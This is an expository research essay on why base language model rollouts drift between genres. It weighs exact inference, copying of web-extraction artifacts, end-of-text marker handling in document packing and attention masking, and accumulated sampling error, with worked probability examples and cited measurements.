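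In other cases, the document type itself contains several genres. If the opening includes a chapter number, a list of tags and a count of reviews, the posterior for a page with comments might be 99.9% before the story begins. When the comments arrive, they can raise that figure by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The text has changed from fiction to forum chat, but the posterior has hardly moved because the document type is the whole page, which includes both. In Xie and colleagues' terms, this is a change of hidden state within the same concept.

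How we define the types therefore affects what counts as drift. Suppose d describes the current passage instead of the whole page. On a page that is certain to have comments after the story, the probability that the current passage is a comment starts near 0 and ends near 1. This probability isn't a martingale, even for a perfect predictor, because it refers to a different passage as the page goes on. If a researcher labelled each passage of many rollouts and found that comments became steadily more common, this wouldn't refute exact inference. The researcher would need to compare the increase with the increase in real pages that have similar openings.

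At a document boundary, the end-of-text marker closes one document and leaves the type of the next one open. If neighbouring documents in the training text were unrelated, exact inference would return to the prior over document types that it had before seeing any text, however certain the type of the previous document had been. A boiler manual would then be as likely after a love story as after any other document.

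### How a small rate adds up

Suppose a rollout has a 2% chance of changing document type in each 1,000 tokens, regardless of what has come before. Over 30,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

If a page's type is fixed but unknown, comments can start at the same initial rate, but the total probability of comments appearing can be very different. Suppose 25% of pages have comments, and on those pages the comments have an 8% chance of starting in each 1,000 tokens. The initial rate is again 2% per 1,000 tokens. But every stretch of story without comments makes it less likely that the page has any, so the rate falls, and the total probability can never exceed 25%.

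| Length of rollout | Constant 2% rate | Fixed type, 25% with comments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 10% | 9% |
| 30,000 tokens | 45% | 23% |
| 100,000 tokens | 87% | 25% |

Telling these patterns apart would take thousands of rollouts at 5,000 tokens, but a few dozen would probably be enough at 100,000. A steady rate of genre switching wouldn't rule out exact inference. If every page of a certain type has the same chance of switching genre at each point, an exact predictor will switch at that rate too.

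A limited context window also keeps the rate from falling to zero. After 30,000 tokens without comments, exact inference in this example would give a rate of about 0.2% per 1,000 tokens. Suppose instead that a model can use only the latest 10,000 tokens and applies the 25% prior to whatever is in its window. After 10,000 tokens of plain story, the probability that the page has comments falls to about 13% and the rate falls to about 1%, and both stay there. If such a rollout continues long enough, comments will almost certainly appear.

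## The view that shifts copy the way web pages were collected

Under exact inference, rollouts would change kind as often as real documents with the same opening do. The copying explanation starts from those documents. Most training text comes from web pages, and a page with a story on it may also carry an author's note, readers' comments, links to other stories and an advertisement. After software has turned such a page into plain text, it could look like this:

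> *Invented example: a story page as training text*
> She set the lamp in the window and waited for the boat.
> Thanks for reading! Part two goes up on Friday.
> marisol_k: THE LAMP. I knew it
> More stories by this author
> Save 20% on candles this week

All five lines belong to one document, so no end-of-text marker separates them. If a model predicts such pages well, its rollouts will move through the parts in much the same order as the page did. On this view, the shift happens because the page continues after the story ends, not because the model has lost track of the story.

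The argument requires only that the model fits its training text. If the argument is right, changes in the kind of text within rollouts should match those in the training documents in type, order and frequency, which researchers could check. But the training documents can differ a good deal from the pages people see in a browser.

### How a web page becomes training text

A browser receives a page as HTML, in which tags mark headings, paragraphs, links and other elements. Extraction software converts the HTML to plain text in roughly three steps. It first divides the page into blocks, such as a paragraph or a menu. It then classifies each block as main content or boilerplate, which includes menus and copyright notices. Finally, it strips the tags, discards the boilerplate and joins the remaining text.

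Software picks out a page's main content with a heuristic, a rule of thumb applied to billions of pages without anyone looking at them. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) describe three common programs in *Beyond a Single Extractor*. JusText classifies each block of text by its length, how much of it consists of links, and how many very common words such as "the" it contains, so it keeps a paragraph of full sentences and drops a row of links. Trafilatura also tries to capture lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse uses simpler rules that run faster. Some developers instead use the plain text that Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the web, supplies with its pages.

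These rules can create abrupt changes that no visitor to the page would have seen. Suppose the heading "14 comments" stands between a story and a long comment. A program like jusText might drop the heading because it is short and keep the comment because it is a paragraph of ordinary sentences. In the training text, the comment would then directly follow the story's last line. A rollout with the same jump would be faithfully copying that pattern, even though it would look as if the model had lost track of the story.

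Li and colleagues ran all three programs on the same pages and put each version through the same filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so with more than one program. The choice of program also affected how well trained models answered questions about tables. JusText generally removes tables, trafilatura writes them in Markdown (a plain-text formatting style), and resiliparse separates the columns with spaces. Li and colleagues trained one model on each program's output, including many pages with tables. On the table questions, the jusText model scored 1.6%, the trafilatura model 3.7% and the resiliparse model 11.9%. The trafilatura model did best on Markdown tables, and the resiliparse model did best on tables with spaces.

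So models pick up the layout that extraction leaves behind, at least for tables. The same design would test the copying explanation. If trafilatura keeps more comments than jusText, a model trained on trafilatura's output should turn stories into comment threads more often than one trained on jusText's. Li and colleagues measured benchmark scores but didn't sample long rollouts.

### One post from a whole thread

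Text extracted from a web page can differ greatly from the original, as in GPT-2's training data. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3 and cleaned them with undisclosed heuristics. The blogger nostalgebraist later searched a large sample of this text for online discussions, hoping to find a natural way to format threads for a Tumblr bot. The sample contained many discussion pages, but they often included only one post from the thread.

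Nostalgebraist traced the problem to a text cleaner called newspaper, and reproduced the result exactly by running it on one of the original threads. Newspaper looks for the part of a page that holds the content. This makes sense for a news article, but in a forum thread it selects a single post. The *Open Web Text Corpus*, a public imitation of GPT-2's data, used the same package on every page and left out documents of fewer than 128 tokens. A lone post would therefore have been kept only if it was fairly long.

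Such training text contains many replies without the posts they answer, and few exchanges between forum users. If shifts copy the training text, GPT-2 should rarely have turned a story into a thread with several participants, even though the web is full of such threads. The copying explanation is about the extracted text, so a count of comment sections on the live web could be a badly misleading test of it.

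Nostalgebraist first thought that GPT-3 was probably unaffected, because Common Crawl would at least supply the text of the whole page. After looking further, nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-3 had the problem too, to some extent. A reader replied that the problem couldn't be too bad, because they had seen GPT-3 write fairly plausible forum discussions with several participants. The reader doubted that it could do this if it had been trained only on documents with one commenter.

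The reader hadn't kept the output, but remembered a username, a date and a comment, then a blank line and the next comment. A real thread looks much like this once software has stripped the tags, so the memory is consistent with copying. Another person in the discussion asked whether GPT-3 was reproducing a real forum's format or could abstract well enough to produce a thread without matching examples. One remembered sample can't settle that, but some whole threads probably survived in GPT-3's training text. Later developers sometimes included threads on purpose. For *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues scraped the comment trees of the discussion site Hacker News, which made up 0.62% of their collection.

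### Leftovers of the page

The clearest example of copying comes from a fine-tuned model, not a base model. A Reddit user fine-tuned GPT-2 on discussion threads from a single Reddit forum, and the model sometimes wrote "[removed]" in place of a comment. Reddit displays this word where a moderator has taken a comment down, so the user had to explain that the model had generated it and nobody had removed anything.

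The website, not a participant, inserts "[removed]" into a discussion, and it ended up in the training text because the threads were collected after moderation. A model that had learned only how people argue would not be expected to produce it. But the fine-tuning had left little doubt about what kind of document the model was writing, so the example shows that a model can copy a website's own text into the right place, not how a base model gets from a story to a thread. The user also filtered out some of these cases before publishing the samples, so the samples can't show how common they were.

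GPT-2 produced similar traces without fine-tuning. Another Reddit user typed "Whom the gods notice, they destroy" into a public website that ran the model. The continuation introduced a series of posts about the future of humanity, with a line saying readers could get links to all of them "here". That sentence makes sense only on a web page, where "here" would be a link. Extracting the text from a page removes the link and leaves the word.

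### What kinds of page the training text contains

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured the mix of formats in 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. They had a large Llama model sort a sample of pages into 24 formats, trained a small classifier to imitate its choices, and ran the classifier on the whole corpus. They also measured how two popular quality filters change the mix. FineWeb-Edu selects for educational pages, and DCLM-fasttext selects for text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

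| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section or forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Comment sections and forums make up more than four times as much of the corpus as stories, poems and song lyrics together. Filtering with DCLM-fasttext nearly triples the share of creative writing and raises that of comments by half, while filtering with FineWeb-Edu cuts both. If shifts copy the training text, base models from different developers should shift in different ways and at different rates.

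The copying explanation depends on how often comments follow a story, and these shares don't measure that. The classifier labels each page with only its most prominent format, so a long story with a few comments below it counts as creative writing. The Llama model gave its chosen format a probability of at least 75% on 79% of the pages in a test set, and some of the other 21% may have been mixed. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) draws on hand-labeled collections in which some pages have more than one label, and calls those pages hybrids.

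Different formats can also read alike over a few sentences. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open training corpus, on 12 features of narrative. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections all scored high on one of these features, focalization, which is the degree to which a passage presents events through somebody's perspective. A few sentences of first-person prose could therefore belong to any of these formats, so the step from a narrator to a blogger is smaller than the difference in format suggests.

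Creative writing was a loose category in the same data. On average across the features, it varied as much as the entire sample did. Johnson and colleagues deliberately over-sampled narrative, so we can't use their work to estimate the share of stories in raw training text. They also averaged the passages from each document, which hides any genre shift within a document.

### How much mixing survives extraction

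A web page contains a lot besides its main content. For *Babbar26 main × genre* (2026), Bournonville, Levy and colleagues marked the main content of 1,111 pages by hand. Converted to Markdown, the pages averaged 58,951 characters, of which only 11,815 were main content. The other four fifths includes link addresses, so it isn't all readable prose.

Annotators had instructions to leave comments, sidebars and links out of articles. Even so, two sets of annotations agreed on only 82% of the elements in articles, compared with about 95% on pages built around something like a form or a search bar. Bournonville and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the subtler boundary between an article, its comments and related items. If people with written instructions disagree about where an article stops, simple rules will presumably let some comments through.

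Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, examined text that had already been extracted and filtered. They had GPT-4o mini label 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents in FineWeb, which its developers extracted with trafilatura. About 14% of the lines were not clean main text. Some of these were formatting errors or bibliographic references, but 2.2% of all lines were promotion or spam, 1.2% contact details, 1.0% navigation and 0.9% legal text. These last four categories total 5.3% of lines, or a little under one line per document on average. They are probably clustered, with several in some documents and none in others.

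A base model trained on FineWeb should therefore follow some of its stories with an advertisement or a copyright notice, and copying alone would explain this. The case for comments is less certain because Henriksson and colleagues count forum posts as clean text, so a well-written comment below a story would probably not be among the 14%.

### Where copying and inference disagree

Supporters of the inference explanation can accept all of this and still object that a model can't copy the structure of a page without recognising what sort of page it is on. Suppose 40% of story pages are fan fiction and the rest are printed novels, and that 60% of the fan-fiction pages and 2% of the novel pages have comments. About 25% of story pages then have comments. A model that added comments to 25% of its stories of each kind would match the overall figure, but it would add too few to fan fiction and far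 too many to novels. To copy both kinds of page, the model has to base its predictions on whether the opening reads like fan fiction.

For a model that fits its training text closely, the two explanations therefore give the same probabilities. The training documents supply the proportions in the mixture formula, and inference applies them to the text so far. When the Reddit user tried the line about the gods again, GPT-2 treated it as a song lyric and added a note about the chorus. The training text can account for both the blog and the song, but its shares of blogs and lyrics don't determine which one a given rollout will become.

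The explanations do conflict over shifts that no real page contains. Copying gives no reason to expect these. Inference might, because a rollout of several thousand words, though unlike any training document as a whole, can still contain evidence about what kind of document it would be. A possible example is the GPT-3 documentation that fell into a loop and then introduced an essay about GPT-2. Web discussions of GPT-2 might explain the ending, but it is harder to imagine a page that starts as genuine documentation and then follows the same sequence.

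Such a shift would have to occur without an end-of-text marker, since otherwise it could come from the way developers join documents. The extracted training text must also contain no document with the same kinds of text in the same order. Checking this requires a large search and a model whose training data is public. If a search of 100,000 comparable documents finds no example, the true rate of such documents is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. If 50 out of 10,000 rollouts still contained the shift, their rate of 0.5% would be more than 160 times that limit, and copying could not explain it.

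Researchers would have to choose the categories of text before searching. If the categories are very broad, almost every sequence exists somewhere on the web. Categories narrow enough to include the story's plot would match no sequence on the web, because the model has just made up the story and no reader has commented on it.

A shift that passed this test would count against copying, but it would not automatically support inference, because the new text might not suit what came before. For example, a boiler manual that interrupts a scene would not suit the story, but readers' comments complaining about a contradiction in it would, even if no page had ever combined those two kinds of text.

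## What the end-of-text marker does in training and in generation

Developers routinely put unrelated documents side by side in training, with only an end-of-text marker between them. A model that writes a love story, emits the marker and continues with a boiler manual could be copying that arrangement. The same shift is harder to explain without a marker. But some training methods keep the model from seeing neighboring documents together, so the shift can have different causes in two models trained on identical text.

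### How documents come to share a sequence

To pack documents, software usually converts each one to tokens and adds a marker at its end, joins the documents in random order into one long stream, and cuts the stream into sequences of equal length, such as the 2,048 tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-3. If each document had its own sequence, the software would have to fill the space after every short one with padding, which uses computing time and teaches the model nothing.

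The cuts fall without regard to where documents begin and end. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of five documents with 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, and sequences of 8 tokens. The 14-token document fills one sequence and runs into the next, pushing its neighbour across a cut, and three of the five documents end up split. A sequence therefore often starts in the middle of a document. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) notes that models trained this way effectively learn to pick up a text at any point. A marker gives such a model good evidence that a document is beginning, which the start of a sequence does not.

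Other developers cut the documents before joining them. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind prepared data for its Gopher model by taking a crop of up to 30,720 bytes from a document and adding a start marker and an end marker to it. A uniformly random starting point would almost never include a document's first token, so the method shifts the range of starting points to include it more often. For a novel of 500,000 bytes, a crop has about a 1.5% chance of starting at the first byte and a 5% chance of reaching the last. The paper describes no exception for crops that end before the document does, so about 95% of the crops from such a novel would have an end marker at an arbitrary point in the story. If a model trained on these crops emitted the marker in the middle of a scene, it would be reproducing a pattern in its training data.

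### Three ways to treat the boundary

When a transformer predicts a token, it uses attention to assign weights to earlier tokens in the sequence, and these weights add up to 1. Developers have to decide whether tokens from an unrelated document in the same sequence can receive any of that weight.

According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 could attend across packed documents during training, and the end-of-text marker gave it enough information to infer that the text before the marker was unrelated. Training therefore includes the same situation as a rollout that continues past a marker, with an old document, a marker and a new document all in the context. If the packing order is random, the old document is no evidence about the new one, so a model that fits its training sequences closely will return to the prior over documents after every marker, as exact inference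 would.

This prior reflects each genre's share of documents rather than its share of tokens. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, used a collection of about 139 million documents, of which 47,848 were books. The books supplied 4.2% of the tokens but only about one document in 2,900. A model that had learned this prior exactly would start a book after about one marker in 2,900, far less often than the books' share of tokens suggests.

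Other developers use a mask that sets the attention weights between documents to zero. The marker then counts as the last token of the old document. Developers can train the model to predict the first token of the next, unrelated document from the marker, or they can leave that prediction out of the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce (*Screening Is Enough*, 2026).

If developers train on the first token after the marker, the model learns which words tend to open documents. It learns nothing more about what follows a marker, because the attention mask hides both the marker and the old document from every later token. Generation software normally applies no such mask. When the context contains a story, a marker and the word "Before", the model is processing a combination that never occurred in training, and it hasn't been trained to disregard the story. The new text might well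 reuse details from the story, such as a lamp and a boat.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection pretrained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. A single marker stood at each document's true end, position numbers restarted with each document, and a mask limited each token's attention to its own document. Reflection also left each document's first token out of the loss, so Beam never learned to predict the first token after a marker. It still produces probabilities there, but these are a side effect of what it learned elsewhere. Once a first token is in place, the text may soon become fluent, and a reader could not tell that the choice of document was arbitrary.

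*Screening Is Enough* uses the marker as a prediction target but never as input. Suppose the documents are a b c d and e f g h i, and sequences have 8 tokens. The model reads a to h, and the correct predictions are b, c, d, marker, f, g, h and i. The model learns to predict when documents end without reading a marker, so a generation loop that fed the marker back would give it a token it had never received in training.

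| Training method | What the model learns to put after a marker | Expected result if a rollout continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, random order | Whole documents of every kind | A sample from the prior |
| Masked attention | At most a first token | A plausible first word, then text that may draw on the old document |
| Masked attention, no loss on first tokens | Nothing | An arbitrary first word, then text that may draw on the old document |

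The random order of training documents is also an assumption. For some of their models, Zhao and colleagues packed each sequence with documents from only one source, such as Wikipedia. For others, they filled each sequence by repeatedly searching for a document similar to the last one. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) also reorders the training text so that related documents share a sequence. Trillion Labs' *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean-focused model whose developers packed English documents with documents in other languages and let attention cross between them. Under these methods, the previous document is evidence about the next one, so a model that fits its training sequences closely would not return to the prior. If it generates one love story after another, that could reflect the packing order used in training.

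### How far the earlier document still matters

Even a model trained with full attention may still attend to the old document. Zhao and colleagues tested this on models with 1.3 billion parameters. They took 256 tokens of one random document, added a marker and a second random document, and measured how much attention the later text gave to the earlier text. After 256 tokens of the new document, models trained without a mask still gave 45–52% of their attention to the unrelated one. Attention spread evenly over all the available text would have given it 50%.

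These figures probably overstate the old document's influence. Transformers often attend heavily to the first token of a sequence, whatever it is, and here that token belonged to the unrelated document.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the marker with a line break and measured the change in perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token (lower is better). Perplexity rose by 14.6% for the model trained on randomly packed documents, 15.3% for the one trained on documents from the same source, and 13.5% for the one trained on similar documents. The 14.6% rise is an extra penalty of about 0.14 nats per token. The share of attention on the old document rose by only 3.4% to 4.6%. So the models without a mask relied on the marker, either to discount the old text or to recognise that a new document was starting.

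For the model trained with a mask, perplexity fell by 0.7%. The marker did not help this model, as expected, because no text had followed a marker in its context during training. The marker also did very little harm compared with a line break, so continuing past a marker may not make a masked model incoherent. But Zhao and colleagues supplied the new document, so their test measures how well a model predicts a given document after a marker, not which document it would have written.

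### What masking changes, and who uses it

Masking generally improves prediction. In Zhao and colleagues' models with 2,048-token sequences, it lowered average perplexity from 9.17 to 8.41. Ding and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 9.64 to 9.53, in a 13-billion-parameter model. Their masked model also did better on four of five groups of tests, including reading comprehension. But its summarization score fell from 12.16 to 11.79 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary.

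Ding and colleagues then tried best-fit packing, which keeps every document whole if it fits into a sequence. With a mask, this gave the same perplexity of 9.53 but raised the summarization score to 13.14. When prompts asked for three-sentence summaries of news articles, the model trained with best-fit packing averaged 3.13 sentences, while the one trained with ordinary packing and no mask averaged 4.89. Ding and colleagues suggest that ordinary packing makes models ramble. That is plausible, because a model that sees more whole documents can better learn how a document's length relates to its beginning, but the two models also differed in masking.

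One reason not to mask is that it slows training. The mask slowed Zhao and colleagues' training by 4% with efficient software and would have slowed it by 52% with a standard implementation. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil-first model, the slowdown was about 2% in a test on a single chip.

Accounts differ on how common masking is. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was uncommon in open training software, but a year later Trillion Labs described it as typical. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that the main stage of pretraining usually has no mask. DeepSeek-V3's developers packed documents without one. Meta found that masks had limited impact in Llama 3's standard pretraining but were important in later training on very long sequences. Olmo 3's public training scripts switch the mask on only for the long-context stage. *KORMo* (2025), a paper on an open Korean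 model, reports adopting masking after it scored 44.48% in a small-scale comparison, against 43.38% without it. Agaram and Beam, both from late 2026, also use masks.

A new document that DeepSeek-V3's base model writes after a marker is a reasonable candidate for a draw from the prior, but one that Beam writes is not. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version is a mixed case because it trained on about 6 trillion tokens without a mask and then 50 billion with one. Its checkpoints from before the long-context stage would be safer for studying boundary crossings.

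### The chance that the document ends here

The marker is one more token in the vocabulary, so a model gives it a probability at every step. The length of a text depends on when the marker comes up, as Bai, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Semantics of the Unwritten*, explain. If hₜ is the marker's probability at step t, then

P(the document continues past n tokens) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

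In a good model, h, the probability that the next token is the end-of-text marker, is close to zero in the middle of a sentence, higher at the end of a paragraph and much higher after "THE END". As with genre shifts, small probabilities add up over a long text.

GPT-2 was bad at predicting where a text ends. Bai and colleagues tested its smallest version on human-written stories from Reddit, which averaged 368 words. When line breaks separated the paragraphs, the model assigned the end-of-text marker a probability of about 1% at the true ending (a perplexity of 103). Fine-tuning on similar stories raised the probability to about 23% (a perplexity of 4.3).

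A single line break at the end of a finished story could make the model far more likely to continue. When the last paragraph also ended in a line break, the end-of-text marker's perplexity was over 26,000, and it stayed above 20,000 after fine-tuning. Perhaps few of GPT-2's training documents ended that way. If the model continued after the story was finished, a change of genre would have been one of the more natural options.

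A model that never trained with the marker can't use it to end a text. Bai and colleagues worked with a Chinese version of GPT-2 that had been trained without the marker, and it kept writing until it reached the length limit. After fine-tuning with an end marker, it ended 76% of its essays, and 93% when the fine-tuning text also had a special token at the end of each paragraph.

### When the software doesn't stop

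Most software stops generating at the marker because the user wanted the rest of one document, and any text after the marker would probably be unrelated. Continuing would also put a masked model in a situation that its training never covered.

Software sometimes fails to stop at the marker. In 2023, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini was using GPT-4 to write code when it emitted its end-of-text marker and continued with text about obesity. In *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›* (Carlini, 2023), he offers an explanation that he calls speculation. The base model probably used the marker for the end of a document, while chat training probably introduced a different token for the end of a conversation. If the software stopped only at the conversation token, the model would continue past the document marker and start sampling from its prior.

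The explanation is consistent with full attention and random packing. But one passage about obesity isn't enough to show that documents appeared in the prior's proportions, and chat training may have changed what GPT-4 wrote after a marker. A model trained with attention masked between documents might also have produced a fluent passage on an unrelated subject, so we can't tell from this case how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

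### Forbidding the marker

People who want a longer text sometimes tell the software to suppress the marker. The software sets the marker's probability to zero and scales up the rest:

P′(w) = P(w) / (1 − P(marker)).

In the middle of a story, this makes almost no difference because the marker had hardly any probability there. Once the story has finished, the effect can be very large.

In the earlier example, the document has a 70% chance of being a story alone, a 25% chance of being a story with reader comments and a 5% chance of being an article quoting a story. If only a page with a story alone would stop when the story ends, the marker's probability at that point is 70%. Suppressing the marker rules out that type of page and raises the probability of a page with comments from 25% to 0.25 / 0.30, or about 83%. Every rollout then changes genre at this point, though only 30% of real pages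 would. The user caused this by suppressing the marker, which restricts the rollout to pages on which something follows the story, so it isn't a model error.

The comments will also end, and the software will suppress the marker again. As this repeats, the rollout moves into rarer and rarer kinds of page, on which the model has had less training. The result isn't a fair sample of long documents either, because suppression only stops the text from ending at the current token and ignores whether the token drawn instead belongs to a page that would end soon afterwards. Suppression also means the software isn't sampling from the model's own probabilities, so the argument that posteriors don't drift on average no longer applies. A count of genre shifts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the marker was available.

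### What to infer from a boundary crossing

The mixture formula applies to the end-of-text marker as to any other token, so a marker is evidence about the type of document it ends. In the finished-story example, a marker rules out a page with comments. A marker in the middle of a scene can be just as informative. Suppose 5% of pages with a certain opening are previews of longer stories, which have a 1 in 500 chance of stopping at any token, while the other pages have a one in a million chance of stopping mid-scene. A mid-scene marker would then raise the probability of a preview from 5% to 99%. The abrupt ending would be normal for a preview, although in a model trained on crops like Gopher's it might only reflect where the software had cut a document. The rebukes that the GPT-4 base model wrote before ending a muddled text are also part of the old document, so anything we infer from them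 is about that document.

After training with full attention and random packing, the document that follows an end-of-text marker should be a fresh draw from the prior, independent of the document before it. Researchers could test this by sampling 1,000 crossings after love stories and 1,000 after boiler manuals. If the model had learned to treat the documents as unrelated, the mix of new document types would be the same in both cases. If 5% of the new documents were love stories after a love story but only 1% were after a manual, the old document would still be influencing the new one. Either the developers had packed related documents together, which their packing code would show, or the model had not learned to disregard what came before the marker.

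## The view that shifts come from accumulated error

The inference and copying explanations work best for a model that fits its training text closely. No model fits perfectly, and according to the error explanation, small errors build up over a long rollout until the text stops being a story.

During training, a base model predicts each token from the existing text that precedes it. If an author wrote "lantern" where the model had put most of its probability on "lamp", the next prediction is still based on "lantern". During a rollout, the model predicts from text that includes its own sampled tokens. If the sampler draws a slightly odd word, the resulting passage resembles few training documents. The model has had little training on text like it, so its next probabilities are a little less accurate, which makes a second odd word more likely. After a few thousand tokens, the context may look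 less like a story than like a badly scraped web page, and the model continues it as a web page.

This mismatch between training and generation affects every base model, whatever its training text contains. It would also explain why long rollouts go wrong even when the opening is still in the context window. People who want long, coherent texts usually lower the temperature or use top-p sampling to avoid unlikely tokens, and this works.

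Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, turn the idea into a small mathematical model. Its training text consists of m tokens, and the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. Generation proceeds normally until the model draws a token that occurred only once in training. From then on, every token has extra entropy C. If q is the chance of drawing such a token at each step, then

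average entropy at step t ≈ H₀ + q × t × C,

where H₀ is the normal entropy. With q = 1/10,000 and C = 3 nats, the average would be about 0.3 nats higher after 1,000 tokens. About one rollout in ten would have derailed by then, and the rest would be unaffected.

More training text makes derailment rarer by an amount that depends on α, because q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). With α = 1.5, a thousand times as much text cuts q to a tenth. With α = 1.1, it cuts q only roughly in half, and with α = 1, it makes no difference. Ordinary prose has an α close to 1, since larger collections keep adding new rare words.

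### The worst case

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had already measured the problem through entropy, by comparing a model's loss on human text with the entropy of the text it generates. The two would be equal if the model matched human text exactly. Expressed as perplexity, GPT-2's figures were 23.7 for human text and 61.2 for its own, as if the number of plausible next words had more than doubled. Two LSTMs and another transformer also had higher figures for their own text, though that transformer's rose only from 28.1 to 34.7.

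Braverman and colleagues also proved how large the gap could become. Let ε be the model's average error per token, measured as the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. In the simplified form that Cao and colleagues give, the entropy at step t can differ from the loss on human text by as much as

ε + √(εt).

For an error of 0.01 nats, this allows a gap of about 3.2 nats after 1,000 tokens and 6.3 after 4,000. The full bound also has a factor for vocabulary size, and it is no longer useful once ε is around 1/T for a text of T tokens.

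The same argument applies to any bounded property of a text, including whether it shifts genre. The share of rollouts with a genre shift can differ from the share of real documents with one by up to √(2εT). To guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points over 1,000 tokens, ε would have to be 0.000005 nats or less. In Ding and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, masking attention between packed documents reduced the loss by about 0.01 nats, so the unmasked model's error was at least 2,000 times that limit.

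A low training loss therefore can't rule out the error explanation. But the bound describes the worst case, and a model with the same ε could drift very little if its errors mostly cancel, so we can only learn how real models behave by measuring them.

### Nineteen base models

Cao and colleagues made the comparison for 19 base models: seven from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), four from Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), three from Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and five from Pythia (0.4 to 12 billion). The human texts were Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum and solutions to programming problems. Each model received 128 tokens of a text, along with the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and generated at most 1,024 more. Each entropy curve averages 5,000 generated samples, and each loss curve 5,000 human texts.

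The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the course of each text. The entropy of the generated text rose well above that loss, and the gap kept widening as generation continued.

Larger models did only a little better on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap as proportional to model size raised to a power, the scaling exponent. An exponent of 0 means size makes no difference. The table compares the approximate fitted exponents with those the derailment model predicts from word frequencies.

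| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | 0.0 | −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | 0.0 | −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | −0.2 | −0.35 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. That difference in size would cut the gap by about half for prose, with an exponent of −0.13, and by about 82% for code, with an exponent of −0.35. If accumulated error causes genre shifts, the largest model should still leave a story fairly often, but its advantage over the smallest should be much greater for code than for prose.

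The predicted exponents are close to the measured ones, although Cao and colleagues caution that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. They suspect the newer families do better because their developers finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text. They couldn't check this because only Pythia's training details are public.

Lowering the temperature reduced the entropy but raised the loss on human text, because it takes probability away from rare words that people use. The temperature that closed the gap was about the same for small and large models, which fits the common practice of using similar sampling settings for both.

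### A flat curve at temperature 1

Asvin G. and Lindsey found no such rise at temperature 1. They had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue 20 pieces of web text at each of several temperatures and tracked its entropy. The entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, fell over time at low temperatures, and rose at a high one.

They also tested the first step of the error explanation directly. Taking 50 passages of web text, they added a single token, which could be anything from the model's top choice to an unlikely one, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. Let H be the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the token's surprise, or −ln of its probability. Their fit for the base model amounts to

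H′ − H ≈ a × (S − H),

where a is a positive constant. A surprising token does make the next prediction more uncertain, as the error explanation requires, but an unsurprising one makes it less uncertain. At temperature 1, S equals H on average, so the two effects cancel. At low temperatures, the sampler mostly draws unsurprising tokens and the entropy falls.

If the cancellation were exact, odd tokens would not accumulate at temperature 1. But the fit only shows that any leftover drift is close to zero per token. If entropy rose by 0.07% per token, it would double in 1,000 tokens, and an effect that small could easily go undetected in a sample of 50 passages.

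The model is unlikely to account for the disagreement, since Cao and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Length might account for it, because the gap in their curves starts small and grows, so short continuations could look flat. The type of text also differed. The web text came from C4, a large cleaned collection, and may resemble the model's most common training text more closely than the start of a Reddit story does.

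Twenty continuations could also be too few to reveal a moderate rise in entropy. If entropy at a given position varied between texts with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the average would have a standard error of about 0.34 nats over 20 texts and about 0.02 nats over 5,000. Looking at many positions helps somewhat, but less than it seems, because neighbouring positions in the same text tend to have similar entropy.

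Cao and colleagues' method may also have inflated their result slightly. They generated text with the full model but calculated its probabilities with a compressed 4-bit version, so the model that scored the text differed slightly from the one that generated it. This would affect texts of all lengths, so it probably can't explain a steadily widening gap. I'd give their result more weight for texts of up to about 1,000 tokens, but neither experiment covers the much longer rollouts in which people usually notice genre shifts.

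### Forecasts that change without new data

For data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses, the martingale property applies to the forecasts themselves. Falck and colleagues tested for this property in six models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

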